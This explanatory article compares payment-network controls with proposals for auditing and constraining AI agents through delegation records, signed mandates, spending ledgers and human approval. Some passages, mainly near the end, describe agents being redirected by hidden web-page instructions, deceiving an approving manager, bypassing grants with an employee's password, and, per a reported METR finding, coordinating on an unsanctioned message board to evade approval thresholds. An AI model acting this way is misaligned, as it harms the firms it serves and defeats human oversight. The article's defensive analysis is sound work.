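ISO 20022, the format that replaced MT 103 and MT 202 COV for cross-border payments on Swift, has separate, labelled elements for the street, town and country. It also has an element for the ultimate debtor, the party on whose behalf the payer is paying. MT 103 had no separate field for that party. The changeover ended on 22 November 2025, though Swift kept a paid conversion service for banks still sending the old format.

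During the changeover, Swift translated messages in the new format for banks that could read only the old one. A long name and a full address often didn't fit, so the translation cut the text short and marked the cut with a plus sign. Swift also delivered the complete original, but a bank whose screening software read only the translation checked less information than the payer's bank had sent.

The new format doesn't guarantee tidy data either. Banks could keep pasting a whole address into free-text lines until November 2026, the deadline Swift set for ending the practice. Under its timetable, the town and country must have their own elements, while the rest of the address may stay as free text. It is too early to say how much this has improved the information. A bank with twenty-year-old customer files has to extract the town from a line of text before it can fill in the new element, and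 the network can check only that the element contains something, not that the customer lives there.

Better addresses should at least reduce false alarms, which are the main running cost of screening. In industry estimates, false alarms commonly make up more than 90 per cent of all alerts. Many of these estimates come from firms that sell screening software, but arithmetic makes them plausible. If ten payments in a million involve a sanctioned party, and a filter catches all ten but also flags one per cent of the rest, staff have to review about 10,010 payments to find ten. Even if structured addresses halved the error rate, 99.8 per cent of the alerts would still be false, because sanctioned parties are so rare.

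The FATF revised Recommendation 16 again in June 2025. For cross-border payments between individuals above 1,000 dollars or euros, the standard payer information will be name, address and date of birth. Financial institutions will also need tools against fraud and error, such as a check that the payee's name matches the account. Countries have until the end of 2030 to implement the changes, 29 years after the first version of the rule.

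### Four kinds of record for agents

Neither MCP nor A2A requires a request to name the person at the start of the delegation chain. An A2A task identifier covers only one exchange between two agents. At the IETF, Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT have proposed a common system of records.

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks her agent for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. Each company may have logged its own part. Without a link between those logs and her original request, she can't tell which of the three agents was at fault or whom to ask for a refund. Flanagan considers this kind of liability perhaps the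 most compelling reason to identify agents.

Under the proposal, every participant records its own part of the job. There are four types of record, which in the traveller's case might contain the following.

| Type of record | Possible content for the flight |
|---|---|
| Interaction | Her request for a cheap flight, and any later question, approval or refusal |
| Delegation | Her agent's grant of authority to the agency's agent, with its scope and expiry time |
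| Action | The booking call: when it happened, which agent made it, for whom, to which service and under what permission |
| Authorisation transition | A change in permission, such as her approval of a higher fare, with the old state, the new state and who caused the change |

The last type is needed because an agent's permissions can change while it works. If the traveller approves a higher fare at noon, an auditor reviewing a booking made at eleven needs to know which limit applied then. The auditor can work out what the agent was allowed to do at any moment by replaying the changes in order.

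### How the records link up

Each record has its own identifier and two others that connect it to the rest. A trace identifier stays the same for the whole job, and a parent identifier points to the event that led to this one. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's examples, an agent creates a calendar entry for a user, and the record of that action points to the conversation in which the user asked for it. A minute later, the agent lets a second agent send email until half past ten. The record of this permission points to the calendar action, so an auditor who starts with a puzzling email can follow the identifiers back to the user's request.

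The identifiers travel with the requests, either inside the access token or in an HTTP header, together with a list of everyone who has acted so far. Participants may add to the list but may not remove or reorder earlier names. The list in the header is a lightweight version for tracing, while a cryptographically protected chain belongs in the token. A later specification would have to define how to reconcile the two.

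A single participant with an older login method can break the protected chain. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to the proposal on an IETF mailing list, asked for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies, fixed keys or home-made session tokens instead of OAuth. Most of the live MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found didn't use OAuth, so such steps aren't rare.

Under the payment rule, a New York bank receives the payer's name so that it can refuse the payment before any money moves. Kühlewind and Birkholz instead want to establish afterwards what happened, and they leave enforcement during the job out of scope. Most of the information therefore stays in storage, and only the context needed to find and connect it travels with the request. This avoids the delays and false alarms of screening every message, but it can't stop the airline from issuing the wrong ticket, because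 people read the records only afterwards.

### Where the records are kept

The records go to an audit store, which could be an ordinary database or a public register. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the auditing service to be independent of the agent it records. They still allow one company to perform several roles, which is simpler to set up but makes it easier for the company to falsify its own records.

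The first version of the proposal, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, was published in May. The September version added another arrangement, in which each agent may run its own store and send its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. This requires more trust in the operators than an outside store would. Between rival countries, though, it may be the most practical choice, because the two sides don't have to agree on a third party. If the booking agency later changes its records, the airline still has the copies it received at the time.

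### The proposal at the IETF

In May 2026 the proposal's backers asked the IETF for a session, aiming to form a working group. Kühlewind (2026) argued in the request, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, that most of the parts already existed. With some extensions, OAuth could handle delegation and HTTP could carry the identifiers, so only the data model for the records would be entirely new. The IETF declined the request on 6 July, and the request's public history gives no reason.

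The backers got their session in November, at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. The 90-minute agenda excluded presentations of draft solutions. It included talks on what end users and companies that set up cloud services would need from an audit. Half an hour was for open discussion of the scope and a draft charter, and the chairs were then to put questions to the room. Only the IETF's leadership can create a working group, and it isn't yet clear whether it will.

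The September text is an individual submission without formal standing, and its field names are placeholders. Developers adopting it today would have to invent many of the details, and two companies that did so separately would probably produce incompatible records.

### What a company's own record proves

Suppose the booking agency keeps its own records and signs each one. When the traveller complains, the agency produces a record in which her agent asked for business class. The signature doesn't show that her agent asked for it, because the agency could have written the record after the complaint, or kept two versions and produced the more convenient one.

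Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's records of itself can't settle a dispute for a third party. Such records can still be useful as admissions. If the agency's record shows a request for economy class followed by a business-class booking, an investigator can probably believe it, because the agency had no reason to invent evidence against itself.

Part of the remedy is a transparency log, a list to which entries can only be added, preferably run by somebody other than the agency. The agency submits each record, or a hash (a short code computed from the record's text), and receives a signed receipt. The agency can then no longer swap the record for another version, or write one in December and claim it dates from October. The log doesn't show whether a record was true when it arrived, and it can't reveal a record the agency never submitted unless someone else's records refer to the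 same event.

Remote attestation checks the software that produced the record. A verification service examines evidence from the agency's machine and confirms which program was running and how it was configured. This makes it harder for the agency to use an altered recording program unnoticed. It provides little information about why a language model running in the approved configuration chose business class.

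The other party's evidence helps most with the traveller's question. Kühlewind and Birkholz want services to record each request as they observed it at their own boundary, instead of copying the agent's account. An investigator can then compare the agency's record of what it sent with the airline's record of what it received. If the two differ, at least one is wrong, but the records alone may not show which.

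Counter-signing would remove that doubt. The agency signs its request, and the airline signs a receipt for the same text and returns it. Each then holds the other's signature, so the agency can't deny asking for business class and the airline can't deny receiving the request. The proposal doesn't require this, though its record formats could accommodate it. Counter-signing would add a signature at every step, which seems reasonable for booking a flight but may be unnecessary for requesting a weather forecast.

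Two signatures are good evidence only if the signers would not gain from the same lie. The agency and the airline may well disagree about who should pay for a refund, so each has a reason to check that the other records the fare correctly. If both profit from passing on the traveller's home address, they can sign matching records that leave the address out, much as a bank and its Iranian customer both benefited from a missing name. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their architecture doesn't solve collusion among all the operators or a hostile service's refusal to record what happened.

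The start of the chain is a weak point too. The company that runs the traveller's agent often also owns the app where she types her request, and it writes the record of what she asked for. If her agent caused the mistake, the airline's records show only that the agent requested business class. To prove that she had wanted something else, she would need a copy of her request on her own device or a signed instruction with a maximum fare.

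### Hiding the chain at the border

A full set of records could expose much about the people and companies involved. Conversations may contain medical details or trade secrets, so Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that a transparency log might receive only a hash while the text stays under the operator's control. The entry would still reveal that an interaction took place and when. An outside company can also learn from the identifiers that travel with a request who took part earlier and roughly how large the job is.

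One of their remedies is to replace the list of participants with an opaque identifier when a request leaves an organisation. Only the originating side can resolve the identifier. A foreign airline would then know that a chain existed but would have to ask the booking agency who was in it, and an agency in a hostile country may not answer. A New York bank that received an MT 202 before 2009 was in a similar position, with a reference number for a payment whose customers only other banks could name.

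The names could instead be encrypted so that only a chosen auditor could read them. Kühlewind and Birkholz already allow for encrypting the chain's identifiers in this way. The airline would normally learn nothing about the traveller, and the auditor could decrypt the chain after a dispute without the agency's help. For traffic between rival countries, both sides would first have to find an auditor they trusted with the key.

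## Spending limits, permissions and human approval

A spending limit can prevent a bad purchase that an audit record could only explain afterwards, if the system that receives the request enforces the limit. Card payments have worked this way for decades. When a customer tries to spend €80 in a shoe shop, the terminal sends the card number, the amount and the shop's identity through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks the payment against the balance, the daily limit and any restrictions, such as a block on foreign purchases. It approves or refuses within a few seconds, and an approval reduces what the customer can still spend that day.

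When a customer pays by card, the shop learns only that the bank has approved the amount, not what the spending limit is. This works because one bank sees every purchase on the account and keeps the running total. Where there is no connection, as on some aircraft, the chip in the card can add up the spending and require contact with the bank once the total reaches a ceiling. The bank accepts a small risk in return for sales it would otherwise lose.

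### Approving one amount and one payee

The EU's second Payment Services Directive also regulates how customers approve payments. Most online payments require strong customer authentication, which combines two kinds of proof, such as a phone and a fingerprint. Under a rule called dynamic linking, the bank must also show the customer the amount and the payee, and her approval produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. If malware changes the payee afterwards, or the shop raises the price from €80 to €800, the code no longer matches and the bank must reject it. For a batch of payments, the code covers the total and the list of payees.

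The European Banking Authority's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) gives the latest fraud figures for the whole European Economic Area (EEA). Fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, about 0.002 per cent of the value of all payments. Card fraud was 17 times higher when the payee was outside the EEA, where the law doesn't require strong authentication and sellers often don't use it. Purchases from distant sellers may be riskier for other reasons too, so the authentication rule probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The benefit of strong authentication was less clear for credit transfers.

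Fraudsters have adapted by persuading customers to approve the payments themselves. Losses from fraudulent credit transfers reached €2.2 billion in 2024, and customers bore about 85 per cent of them, mainly because of such scams. Dynamic linking doesn't help a customer who sees the correct amount and payee but believes a false story about why she should pay. In Ireland, losses rose by more than a quarter in 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026).

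### Signed mandates for agents

Dynamic linking is designed for a customer who is there to see the price. But someone who tells an agent to buy shoes when the price falls below $100 may be asleep when it does. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, signed statements of what an agent may buy. More than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, supported the protocol's launch, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

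AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides the authority between two mandates. The shop verifies the checkout mandate, which covers the goods, and the company that supplies the payment details (here called the payment provider) verifies the payment mandate, which covers the money.

1. The agent drafts both mandates, with the acceptable shoes and shops, the maximum price, an expiry time and the agent's own public key.
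2. A separate screen, which must run ordinary software and not a language model, shows these conditions to the user. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software signs the mandates. AP2 calls them "open" because no particular purchase is attached yet.
3. When the price falls, the shop sends the agent a signed checkout with the final details. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that checkout.
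4. The payment provider compares the closed payment mandate with the conditions the user approved, and issues a payment token.
5. The shop does the same with the checkout mandate before it takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts.

If the user is present, she can approve the closed mandates herself. This is close to dynamic linking, because her approval covers one checkout with one price and one seller. An open mandate replaces the exact price with a range, and it is unclear whether a range would satisfy the European rule.

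The conditions are specific enough for software to test. AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes limits on the amount, the payees, the payment date and the card or account, as well as a total budget for repeated purchases. Under AP2's *Agent Authorization*, whoever verifies a mandate must test every condition and treat an unfamiliar one as failed, so an outdated shop system can't ignore a new kind of limit. The specification is still inconsistent about units, because it defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents but gives 100.50 as an example. A system that read a limit of 20,000 cents as 20,000 dollars would allow a hundred times the intended amount.

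Universal Commerce Protocol's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), which covers online shopping by agents, requires a shop to refuse to complete a purchase without a mandate if both the shop and the agent platform have declared support for AP2. The requirement doesn't apply when the platform hasn't declared support, so a shop that wants the protection has to turn such platforms away.

A mandate is also only as trustworthy as its signer. In one version, the user holds a digital credential from an issuer that the shop trusts, such as a bank. In a simpler version, the agent's provider signs with its own key, and the shop trusts the provider to have obtained the user's consent. A provider that earns a commission on sales would then be vouching for the user's consent to purchases it profits from, much as a telephone carrier vouches for callers who pay it.

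The card networks have similar schemes. Mastercard worked with Google to develop one called Verifiable Intent, and Universal Commerce Protocol Blog's *Agent Payments Protocol* reports that both it and AP2 went to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, in May 2026. Visa has connected its own agent payments to ChatGPT. FIDO's standard isn't finished. Dock, which sells tools for issuing mandates, advises developers in *Truvera enables AP2 mandate issuance* to treat the current AP2 version as a baseline. Existing card checks apply in the meantime. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the card issuer, the payment provider or the shop can challenge a purchase through the bank's usual approval screen.

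### Authority that can only shrink

AP2 doesn't yet cover an agent that passes its mandate to another agent, though agents often divide a job among specialists. With an ordinary OAuth token, the receiving system usually can't tell whether an agent has more authority than the agent that delegated to it. Reece therefore proposes that a relying party should be able to verify, from the delegated authority alone, that no delegation step has widened it.

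A chain of signed grants can carry limits from one agent to the next. A company signs the first grant, which contains its agent's public key and the limits on that agent. That agent uses its private key to sign a grant for the next agent, with limits that are the same or tighter. The relying party receives the whole chain, checks each signature and compares each grant with the one before. An agent that received a limit of €1,000 can write €2,000 into the next grant, but the relying party will see both numbers and refuse the request. If the agent changes the earlier number, the company's signature no longer matches.

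This comparison is easy for amounts, dates and lists of sellers but unreliable for free text, since software can't confidently determine whether "office equipment" is narrower than "things the Stuttgart office needs". The IETF's *AI Agent Authorization* (2026), a draft, would put the conditions into a small program that the receiving server runs, such as one that allows an addition to a shopping cart only up to an amount of 50. Proving that one program is always stricter than another can be very hard. The server can avoid needing that proof by running every program in the chain and allowing an action only if it passes all of them, because an added condition can then only reduce what the agent may do.

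### A German agent with €5,000

A machine builder in Stuttgart needs a few replacement sensors to restart a production line. It authorises its purchasing agent to spend up to €5,000 on them within 24 hours. The agent delegates the search to two other companies' agents, one in Singapore and one in São Paulo, which have information about local suppliers. The table describes a case in which everyone accepts the Stuttgart firm's key and can read the same chain of grants, which isn't yet true in practice.

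| Relying party | What it can check | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in Singapore or São Paulo | The firm's signature, the cap, the expiry time, and that the grant names its own key | Whether the other agent has received the same money |
| Supplier in Singapore | Every signature, that the price is within every cap, that the time hasn't run out, and that the ordering agent holds the right key | Orders placed in São Paulo |
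| Supplier in São Paulo | The same for its own order, if the price and the cap are in the same currency | Orders placed in Singapore |
| The firm's payment provider | The payment's amount, payee and date, and the total of all payments it handles for the firm | Payments through other providers, and whether the sensors fit the machine |

Different clocks are easy to handle because the expiry can be set in universal time. Currency is harder. AP2 requires the payment to be in the currency of the limit, so a quote of 500 reais would be rejected under a €5,000 limit even though it is worth far less. The Brazilian supplier would have to quote in euros, or the firm would have to set a separate limit in reais. Suppliers that rely on stored lists of cancelled grants may also accept a grant that the firm cancelled an hour earlier.

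### How €5,000 becomes €10,000

If the purchasing agent gives each of the other agents a cap of €5,000, neither grant is wider than the original. The agents in Singapore and São Paulo each order sensors for €5,000. Each supplier checks the signatures, the cap and the time, and correctly finds nothing wrong. The firm now owes €10,000, and with ten agents it could owe €50,000.

Each supplier can check that its own order is no more than €5,000. But the firm wanted the total of all orders to stay below that figure, and no supplier sees them all. Narrowing each agent's permissions therefore limits what that agent can do, but not what several agents can do together.

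A single agent could cause the same trouble by presenting one mandate to two shops. AP2 forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless it has received a rejection of the previous attempt. This rule relies on the agent to comply, even though the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. AP2's budget condition is safer because whoever verifies it must keep a running total, but not every product does so yet. According to its documentation, Farigate, which checks AP2 mandates, records budget limits but does not enforce them across payments.

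The firm could avoid overspending by splitting the budget in advance, with €3,000 for Singapore and €2,000 for São Paulo. Each supplier can then check an order without contacting anyone. But if the best offer is €3,500 in São Paulo, the agent there can't accept it, even if none of the €5,000 has been spent. The Singapore agent would first have to give up part of its share.

Splitting the money also relies on whoever divides it. A purchasing agent that has followed hidden instructions on a web page could still sign two grants of €5,000, and no supplier would see both. A safer design would keep the signing key in ordinary software that adds up the grants and that the model cannot override.

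A shared ledger would let either agent use the full budget. Before a supplier accepts an order, it asks the ledger to reserve the money. The ledger must check the balance and make the reservation in a single step, so that two requests arriving together can't both succeed. If Singapore reserves €5,000 first, the ledger rejects São Paulo's request. If the sale isn't completed, the ledger releases the money. Dakota, a payment provider, documents a ledger with separate caps for each payee and for the agent as a whole. It also counts scheduled payments against the period in which they fall due, so an agent can't commit the same money twice.

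A ledger has the same drawbacks as the remote identity checks that Reece wants to avoid, since it must always be available and its operator learns what the firm buys. It still seems the better choice for payments, because they usually pass through an account whose provider keeps a balance anyway, and the seller has good reason to wait for confirmation.

Other limits apply to actions that don't go through a bank. If the firm allows its agents to copy 1,000 customer records in total, the records may sit in several companies' databases, and none of those companies keeps a joint count. Splitting the limit among the agents is probably more practical in this case, even if some shares go unused. Combining the two methods would also work, with small fixed allowances for routine actions and a ledger for anything larger, much as a chip card handles small payments offline and contacts the bank for larger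 ones.

### Asking a person first

Supabase, a database company quoted by Model Context Protocol (MCP), plans to use MCP's approval questions to have users confirm the cost of a new project or approve a command that would delete data. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three responses: accept, decline, and cancel, which covers closing the window without choosing. The client must show which server sent the question and offer a way to decline. But the specification only recommends that clients include approval controls, and it lets developers decide what form the interaction takes.

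Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* explains that the client in the official Ruby kit answers these questions automatically once a developer has registered a handler. The handler is code and need not involve a person.

The server gets better evidence if it sends the user to its own web page. MCP requires this for passwords and payment details, which must not pass through the client. The server can require the user to log in again on that page, and it receives the result directly. Even this fails if the agent controls a browser in which the user is already logged in. Reece notes that, in general, when an agent acts with a person's own credentials, no evidence can show that the approver was not the agent.

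A2A has a task state for missing input, which Google Cloud's *REST Resource* describes as needing additional user input. AG2's *Advanced*, part of the documentation for an agent framework, shows how a developer can forward the request for input to a person at a keyboard. But the request often goes to another agent, which may answer without asking a person.

Approval is harder to arrange across several companies. The Stuttgart firm might want a manager to confirm any order above €2,000, including those the Singapore agent places. Reece proposes that the grants themselves include this requirement, and that later grants may tighten it but never remove it. The manager's approval would cover one exact order, including the goods, the seller and the firm on whose behalf the agent is buying. It would work only once, and a supplier whose software didn't recognise the requirement would have to refuse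 the order. This resembles dynamic linking, extended to a seller several steps away from the person who approves.

Single-use approvals are vulnerable to sabotage if the supplier's system cancels an approval whenever it refuses an order. An attacker can then submit slightly incorrect orders, forcing the manager to approve the real one again and again. Reece therefore wants an approval to count as used only when the supplier accepts the order.

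Two projects, EMILIA and OASNT, have told Reece that they can already tie an approval to one exact action and prevent its reuse. Neither passes the approval requirement down the delegation chain yet. OASNT keeps it in the receiving system's own settings, so the Singapore supplier would have to learn of the €2,000 rule separately, perhaps from a contract. Reece also reports having an implementation that meets every requirement, but has not published the details.

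### A scorecard for five protocols

*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) makes the strongest published claim that agent protocols lack human oversight. It scores five protocols on six functions, giving two points if the specification fully defines a function, one if it covers part of it and none if the function is absent. The protocols are MCP, A2A, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents, and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain.

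| Function | MCP | A2A | ACP | ANP | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting and removing members | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Structured debate | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preserving dissent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Escalation to a human | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit and replay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Total out of 12 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

ERC-8004 loses one of the two points for audit because the blockchain provides its tamper-evident history, and the standard doesn't define how to reconstruct a decision from that history. No protocol fully covers any function, and three functions, including escalation to a human, are missing from every protocol.

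Most of these functions concern groups of agents that reach decisions together. Kang and Diponegoro drew them partly from parliamentary procedure and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and their main example is five agents deciding whether a system meets compliance rules. A firm that sends an agent to buy sensors has little use for votes or minority opinions. Kang and Diponegoro also exclude payments, so AP2's limits don't count toward the total. A low total is therefore weak evidence that a protocol can't restrain an individual agent.

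The zero for human escalation is more relevant, but it looks too harsh. Kang and Diponegoro considered MCP's questions to the user but excluded them because nothing in the protocol sends a decision to a person when risk is high or confidence is low. However, they define escalation as both the conditions and the mechanism for involving a human, and they give one point for covering part of a function. MCP has a mechanism without conditions, so it seems to earn that point. A2A's input state, which they don't discuss, might earn it for a similar reason, although another agent may answer instead of a person.

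Newer specifications change little. Kang and Diponegoro scored the November 2025 version of MCP, and the July 2026 revision still doesn't specify which actions need a person's approval. The one point they gave MCP for audit looks weaker now, because the revision removed sessions, on which they had partly based it, and deprecated MCP's logging feature. Scoring ACP separately was odd, since it had merged into A2A in August 2025, as Ghumare recounts.

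AP2 comes closer to real escalation. In its *Flow Examples*, a shop or payment provider that can't determine whether a purchase meets the user's conditions can return an error that brings the user back to approve it directly. This provides both a condition for asking a person and a way to do it, but only for purchases. For everything else, whoever builds the server or the agent still decides when to ask.

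### What no interface can check

A supplier that makes every possible check learns whether an order is within the grant, but not why the agent placed it. If hidden text on a product page causes the Singapore agent to spend €4,900 on sensors that don't fit, the order still passes every check. Reece excludes this kind of misuse from the proposal, because limits on authority can't correct an agent's reasoning.

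The IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), another draft, proposes sending the user's original intent along with the permissions. A supplier could then notice an obvious mismatch, such as a request for sensors followed by an order for gift cards. But if the order matches the stated intent, the supplier still can't tell what else the agent is trying to achieve.

An agent can also deceive the person who approves a purchase. It might show the manager in Stuttgart the right price and supplier, but falsely claim that a cheaper supplier has run out of stock. The approval would still be valid, as it is when a bank customer approves a payment to a scammer. Reece notes that evidence of approval can identify the text a system was meant to display, but can't prove what the manager understood.

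Grants also have no effect on an agent that doesn't use them. If the purchasing agent has an employee's password, it can log in to a supplier's website and order as that employee, and the supplier sees an ordinary customer. The firm can prevent this by giving the agent no credentials other than the grant, but an outside supplier can't verify that the firm has done so. Agents can also coordinate outside the approved channels. METR (August 2026), an independent evaluator, reports that OpenAI's agents did so on an unsanctioned message board in July 2026. If two agents agreed in this way to split a €3,800 order in half, each half would be below the €2,000 approval threshold, and each supplier would receive a valid request.

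## Getting members to comply

In February 2016, thieves sent valid payment instructions in the name of Bangladesh's central bank. The bank kept dollars at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and moved them by sending instructions over Swift. *SWIFT’s Customer Security Program* (Dhavase, 2022) reports that an employee had downloaded a fictitious job applicant's CV that contained malicious software. The hackers spent months inside the bank's systems gathering passwords. The payment instructions they then sent carried the bank's genuine authentication.

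Fortune (2016) reported that the hackers tried to take nearly $1 billion. Most of the transfers failed, but $101 million left the account. According to The Financial Express' *Dhaka court orders seizure of $81m from Filipino bank* (2025), a Sri Lankan bank returned $20 million, and the other $81 million reached four accounts at a bank in Manila. The thieves then laundered it through casinos. In August 2026, The Daily Observer reported that about $66 million was still missing.

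Swift found no sign that anyone had broken into its own network. The weak point was a member's computers, which Swift didn't run and couldn't inspect.

### Swift's security programme

Swift responded with the Customer Security Programme, a set of security requirements for every institution on the network. The first version had 16 mandatory controls and 11 advisory ones. Mandatory controls cover basic precautions, such as installing security updates, limiting who can reach the payment system and dividing sensitive tasks between employees. Swift often introduces a control as advice and makes it mandatory a few years later. The 2026 version has 26 mandatory controls and 6 advisory ones.

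Each year a bank goes through the following steps.

1. It compares its systems with the current controls.
2. An assessor checks the result. Swift's *Customer Security Programme* allows an outside firm to do this, or the bank's own risk, compliance or internal audit department.
3. Between July and December the bank files an attestation, in which it vouches for its own compliance. If it doesn't meet a control, it gives a date by which it will.
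4. Other members can ask to see the details. The bank decides whether to share them.
5. Swift can report the bank to its financial supervisor for failing to attest, failing a mandatory control or skipping the assessment. Swift's *Submit KYC-Security Attestation* adds that supervisors can see such failures in a live application.

Some companies that use Swift have no financial supervisor. Swift reserves the right to report these companies to the partners they exchange messages with, as Swift's *Enhancing security; increasing transparency* explained when the programme began.

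A bank that reports in its attestation that it fails a control stays on the Swift network, according to BDO's *Swift Customer Security Programme v2026*. The consequences depend on its supervisor and its partners. A partner can block the bank's messages through a Swift tool that controls who may write to whom, or ask difficult questions before opening a new account. Partners that never look at the attestation put no pressure on the bank.

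### What the compliance figures cover

The latest figures come from Swift's *Annual review 2024*. The earlier ones come from its announcement after the first deadline and its *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022).

| Year | Customers with an attestation | Their share of Swift traffic | Attesting customers with an independent assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 89% | Over 99% | Not yet required |
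| 2021 | 89% | Over 99% | Over 94% |
| 2024 | 94% | Over 99% | 91% |

Participation was high from the start, although Dhavase gives 77 per cent for the first round and doesn't explain the difference. Multiplying the percentages in the last row suggests that about 86 per cent of customers had both an attestation and an independent assessment in 2024.

These figures count all filings, including any that report a missing control, so 94 per cent is not the share of banks that meet every control. The share of traffic is also less reassuring than it looks, because thieves can use a bank that sends few messages if other banks will act on them. CPMI's *Reducing the risk of wholesale payments fraud related to endpoint security* (2018), a strategy from a committee of central banks, warned that weak security at a single endpoint can be enough for fraud. If the remaining 6 per cent applies to all 11,500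 institutions on the network, about 700 had no valid attestation.

Assessors seem to find problems that banks miss. Deloitte's *80% of major financial institutions failed their initial 2025 Swift CSP assessment* reports that the failure rate fell to 10 per cent after the banks fixed the problems and Deloitte reassessed them. Deloitte sells these assessments and counted only its own clients. It also describes the result inconsistently, writing in one sentence that the 80 per cent failed every control, which is hard to believe of large banks. Even so, the fall suggests that a bank checking itself would have attested to controls it didn't have. Swift also picks some members at random each year for a compulsory outside assessment.

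It is harder to tell whether the programme has reduced theft. Dhavase, citing Swift's measurements, writes that the sums thieves targeted fell by a factor of three and that banks recovered more of what was stolen. But Swift reported in 2019 that thieves had switched from transfers of more than $10 million to ones between $250,000 and $2 million, perhaps to attract less attention. The programme covers every member, so there is no group of banks outside it for comparison.

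### Moving the loss to whoever lags behind

Card networks changed their members' behaviour by changing who pays for fraud. A magnetic stripe holds fixed data that a thief can copy onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so copied data is little use at a chip terminal. Until October 2015, American banks generally bore the loss when somebody used a counterfeit of one of their cards in a shop.

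From then on, the loss fell on whichever side hadn't adopted chips. If a thief copied the stripe of a chip card and used the copy at a shop with an old terminal, the shop's bank had to pay, and it normally recovered the money from the shop. If the customer's bank had never issued a chip card, that bank paid. Shops didn't have to buy new terminals, but those that kept their old ones risked having to cover losses from fraud.

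Visa counted 392,000 American merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and 3.7 million in June 2019. At merchants that had upgraded, losses from counterfeit cards were 87 per cent lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. That figure excludes merchants that hadn't upgraded, where thieves could still use copied magnetic stripes.

Fraud also moved online, where card chips don't help. The Federal Reserve estimated that in-person card fraud in the United States fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion, raising the total. Online shopping was growing anyway, so the chips probably don't account for the whole increase.

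Britain had made the same change in 2005, and its experience is more relevant to international standards. Counterfeit losses on British cards fell from about £130 million in 2004 to £97 million in 2005, but by 2008 they had reached £170 million. Criminals copied the magnetic stripes that British cards still had and used the copies in countries whose terminals didn't read chips. British banks were still losing money because shops in those countries hadn't complied, even though British shops had.

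The networks also made exceptions where compliance was expensive. American petrol stations would have had to replace or rebuild their pumps, so the networks moved the stations' deadline from 2017 to 2020 and then to April 2021.

### Putting countries on a list

The FATF, which wrote the rule on naming the payer, puts pressure on governments. Its assessors examine a country's laws and how well they work. Countries with serious gaps that agree to a plan to fix them go on the grey list. The FATF asks its members to apply extra checks or countermeasures to the few countries on the stricter black list. The FATF can't fine anyone, and foreign banks do most of the enforcing by asking listed countries' banks more questions, charging them more or dropping them as customers.

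The Philippines shows how slowly this can work. In 2016 its anti-money-laundering law didn't cover casinos, which helped the thieves hide the trail of the money stolen from Bangladesh. Congress extended the law to casinos in July 2017. The FATF still put the country on the grey list in June 2021, partly over the organisers who bring foreign gamblers to casinos. It took the country off the list in February 2025.

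Economists disagree about how much a listing costs. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in a study for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used Swift data and found a smaller effect. Listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments but sent as many as before, and the study found little sign of an effect on trade. The larger estimate is difficult to interpret because countries with weak institutions are more likely both to be listed and to deter investors for other reasons.

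In 2022 the FATF reported that 76 per cent of countries had satisfactorily adopted its recommendations, up from 36 per cent in 2012, but it gave much lower ratings for how well the resulting laws worked in practice. A government facing a listing can pass a law in a few months, while training investigators and winning cases takes years.

The pressure also depends on a country's standing. FATF members decide by consensus, and a large economy has allies among them and trading partners around the world. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but didn't blacklist the country over the next two years, despite Ukraine's requests. This is discouraging for agent traffic between rivals, because the governments that most need outside pressure are often the hardest to blacklist.

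### Legal orders, and the internet's late security

A law is the most direct way to get members to comply, but it binds only those under the government's authority. The US order that federal websites use HTTPS helped because many other sites were also adopting it. The government had less influence in 2008, when it told its agencies to sign their domain names using DNSSEC, a set of extensions that lets a computer check that it has received the correct address for a website. Many agencies missed the 2009 deadline, and most private websites still don't sign their domain names.

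DNSSEC is one of four late upgrades that Bucknall and colleagues compare. The early internet was a small academic network whose users mostly trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disabled over 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those online. A paper published soon afterwards showed that an attacker could pose as a trusted computer because the basic protocols didn't verify where a message came from. By then, replacing the protocols meant persuading everyone who used them to switch.

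| Standard | What it adds | Published | Adoption | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encryption between browser and website | 2000 | Half of the most popular sites still unencrypted by default in 2017; widespread now | Certificates cost money and were hard to install |
| DNSSEC | Signed answers to the question of where a website is | 2005 | Below 10% | Little benefit to one adopter until others join |
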